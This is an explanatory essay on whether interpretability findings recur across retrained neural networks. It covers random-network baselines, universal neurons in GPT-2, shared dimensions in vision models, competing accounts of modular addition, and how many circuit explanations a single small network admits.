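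For the third step, the team could instead align whole layers and take the neuron paired with neuron 17. But that neuron may not be the closest match to neuron 17, so searching the whole network is more direct when the finding concerns a single neuron. Using separate texts for the search and the test matters because the best match among many thousands of neurons will look good partly by luck.

The fourth step can miss a real mechanism if another part of the network takes over when the neuron is off. The team should therefore also test sufficiency, by checking whether activating the neuron makes the model behave as if the input contained a negation.

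The ten networks might give these results:

| Result | Seeds |
|---|---|
| A neuron tracks negation, and switching it off does the predicted damage | 6 |
| A neuron tracks negation, but switching it off does little | 2 |
| No single neuron passes, but a combination of neurons tracks negation | 1 |
| Nothing passes | 1 |

The finding as stated holds in six of ten seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%, so ten seeds give only a rough estimate. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. The weaker finding, that some neuron tracks negation, holds in eight seeds, and the team should report the two results separately.

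### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately didn't correct for testing many places in the brain at once, so a standard analysis found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations) can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

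The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

In the negation example, each random network should contribute the score of its best neuron, because the team also searched for the best neuron in the trained networks. If 3 of 100 random networks have a neuron that scores 0.66 or more, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks can give p = 0.048, but only if none of them scores as high as the trained one.

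In three tests with 100 random networks each, this comparison weakened results that looked strong against guessing:

| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, from BERT | Every layer is clearly better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Layers do better, most of all the middle ones | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
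| The location of a named place, from Pythia 160M | Even the token vectors are much better | The last layers are significantly better |

The token vectors already contain much of the information, and random layers pass a lot of it on. In the test with place names, the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the trained layers computed it.

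Retraining cannot replace the comparison with a random network, because an artefact of the method can appear in every retrained network. If random networks usually contain a neuron that responds to "not", the finding could hold in ten out of ten retrained networks and still provide no evidence about the effects of training.

Other baselines are narrower. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and shuffling the labels tests whether the method finds patterns in noise. Randomly rotating a layer's activations tests whether individual neurons matter more than arbitrary directions.

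### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues used a rotation of this kind as a baseline when they compared five GPT-2 Medium models with different seeds. For every neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. They averaged the four correlations and subtracted the average they got after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary.

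Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had a good match in all of them. For universal neurons, the correlations with the most and least similar models differed by only about 0.1 on average.

Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to one word, to the previous token, to a position in the text or to a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded mainly to that letter. Some neurons responded to grammatical properties, including negation, so findings like the invented one can recur.

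The test misses information that the models spread over different combinations of neurons, so the low percentage does not show that they learned mostly different things. Some patterns also recurred in groups of neurons. In all five models, neurons that raise the probability of a set of related tokens became more common after the middle layers, but neurons that lower the probability of such tokens outnumbered them at the very end.

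Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on five GPT-2 Small models at several points in training. They used 5 million tokens and scored each pair of models separately. Three-quarters of the way through training, the share of universal neurons depended heavily on the threshold:

| Minimum difference from the baseline | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
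| 0.4 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.4% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, so they are not passing coincidences.

Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 Small barely depends on about 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which would be very surprising. The result needs repeating with equal-sized groups before anyone concludes that the recurring neurons are the important ones.

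Runs with different seeds can also differ in how a structure develops. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs of a small language model and found very similar large-scale organisation. All four developed a distinct group of spacing tokens, but some tokens broke away from the main body during training in only two of them. The researchers had studied only one seed closely and could not explain the difference.

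### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for recurring findings in 162 models with many different designs. They showed each one 22,248 photographs of objects and built a table S of how similarly its second-to-last layer responded to every pair. They then approximated the table as

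S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column, or dimension, lists how strongly every photograph belongs to some group, such as animals or red things. Because all the models' columns refer to the same photographs, the researchers could match them directly, without aligning any weights.

They matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and averaged each dimension's similarity to its 161 partners, after correcting for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model typically agreed only to 0.84, so some of the disagreement between models comes from the method.

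Dimensions that recurred were much easier to understand. People found no common theme in the top photographs for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Architecture, training data, training objective, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions recurred. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the result also passes a dead-salmon test.

However, the dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to that model's table of similarities as the universal ones did, so they are not just noise. A researcher who studies only the dimensions that recur will get a clearer but incomplete picture of each network.

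The 162 models are also less varied than they may appear, since 150 of them are convolutional networks or transformers. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that findings of universality may hold only for systems with similar designs that learn from similar, human-made data. Training on photographs that people took and selected could lead very different networks to learn the same categories.

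### One task, several descriptions: modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks learn it perfectly, so researchers can study their algorithms in detail. Many of these networks place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the number of positions, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The frequency determines the order of the numbers around the circle.

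Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways to add numbers on such a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers and uses its direction from the centre. The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock face with k = 1, both 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 give 1. The Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre.

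Zhong and colleagues trained networks with p = 59. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved like the Clock. In one with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores for a single frequency, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Adjusting the strength of attention moved networks from one pattern to the other. Only 34% of one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular number representations, and deeper networks passed less often.

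In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a wider family of tasks that includes modular addition. They found evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles but implement them differently, rather than strong universality, in which every network learns the same features and circuits. Their networks consistently used one general algorithm, but the seed affected which components they learned (frequencies, in the case of addition), how many, and in what order.

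Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined Zhong and colleagues' own published models. They studied all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency together. Each neuron approximately computes

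cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group's activations form a flat disc, as the Pizza account predicts. If they are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring. In both the Clock and the Pizza model, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, so both had the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs use the same algorithm and that the original Clock does not arise in practice.

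This is strong evidence that the first layers work alike, but it does not remove every difference. The scores of Zhong and colleagues' two models still depend on the distance between a and b to very different degrees. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, also forms a torus and not a disc. Whether a finding about modular addition recurs therefore depends on how specific it is:

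| Finding | Does it recur? |
|---|---|
| "The network uses frequency 17" | Not reliably, because the seed affects the choice |
| "The score does not depend on the distance between a and b" | Only with some designs and settings |
| "First-layer neurons add a wave in a to a wave in b" | Approximately, in all the designs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues discuss |

Putting the networks into any standard form would not make the first finding recur, because reordering or rescaling neurons does not change a neuron's frequency.

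### Enforcing symmetry during training

Someone who controls training can make the mechanism easier to read. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) does this for in-context classification, where a transformer classifies a new point using labelled examples in its input. The correct answer does not depend on the order of each point's features, and if the classes are renamed, only the name of the answer changes. Ordinary training does not enforce these symmetries in each layer, so the learned weights looked disordered.

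The researchers shuffled the feature and label coordinates before each attention layer and unshuffled them afterwards:

Z_next = Z + Attention(ZP)Pᵀ,

where Z holds the current vectors and P is a permutation. A fixed P would achieve nothing, because the weights could absorb it. They therefore drew a new P at every pass, so that no layer could rely on a particular order.

The trained weights then had a simple pattern, from which the researchers could read a rule for each layer. If X holds the features of the examples and Y their labels, the layer computes

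A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)

and then adds α′AX to X and γ′AY to Y. The four Greek letters stand for numbers that the network learns. Each example therefore moves towards others with similar features or the same label, and the new point gathers evidence about its class in a similar way.

The constrained networks' predictions, and the examples that influenced them, matched those of ordinary networks about as closely as ordinary networks matched each other. When the researchers averaged the predictions of five runs of each kind, the probabilities matched with an R² above 0.98 over 10,000 tasks. The researchers also reproduced the weight pattern at the level of new data. When they retrained networks on tasks with wrong labels, unlabelled examples or differently shaped classes, the same pattern returned, although the learned numbers changed.

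However, the method trains a new network under a constraint that favours regular weights, rather than putting an existing network into standard form. Similar behaviour does not prove that the ordinary networks follow the same rule inside. The models were also very simple, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers or normalisation.

### Several explanations of one network

A finding can fail to recur even without retraining, because two teams may explain the same weights differently. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task alone. They found 85 circuits that solved it perfectly. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent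 interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and changed the network's activations to find places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. In further tests, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

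*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Removing either neuron leaves a circuit that still works. One team may therefore report that A carries the input to the output, while another reports that B does. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't resolve the disagreement, because both circuits contain one neuron.

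A more demanding test, which forces one neuron to a chosen value, can distinguish these explanations. When X is 1, forcing A to 0 leaves the full network's output at 1 because B is still 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output to 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the explanation that includes both neurons predicts every result.

If both teams agreed to report whichever circuit came first in a standard neuron order, they could both choose circuit A, but their explanation would still be incomplete. For a retraining study, it is better to fix the search method in advance and report every circuit that passes in each seed. Otherwise, a team that finds circuit A in one network and circuit B in the next may conclude that the networks differ, even though each contains both circuits.

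Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps to predict or control the network. Even then, two teams can compare their predictions, not just which neurons they chose.

### Whether standardised weights improve reproducibility

Kutomanov's claim that standardised weights make research easier to reproduce is plausible when the only obstacle is notation, but the GPT-2 results suggest that much disagreement would remain without that obstacle. Gurnee and colleagues searched all the neurons in the other models for matches, so their order could not affect the result, and the GELU neurons in these models have no other symmetry. Sorting or aligning the feed-forward neurons before the search would therefore not have raised the number of matches, and at least 95% of the neurons fell below the threshold.

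Standardising weights also does not determine a single explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found thousands for one fixed set of weights. If the units are learned features, differences between dictionaries add more variation.

Neither Kutomanov nor the studies of recurrence described above measured how often findings recur with and without canonical weights. A direct test could start with 50 published findings about one network and ten retrained copies of it. Different teams would look for each finding in the copies using raw weights, canonical weights, aligned weights or a search by activations, with the same causal test and time limit. If canonical weights were better only than checking the same position in the raw weights, their benefit would be convenience. If they also led to more confirmed findings than a search by activations, that would support Kutomanov's broader claim.
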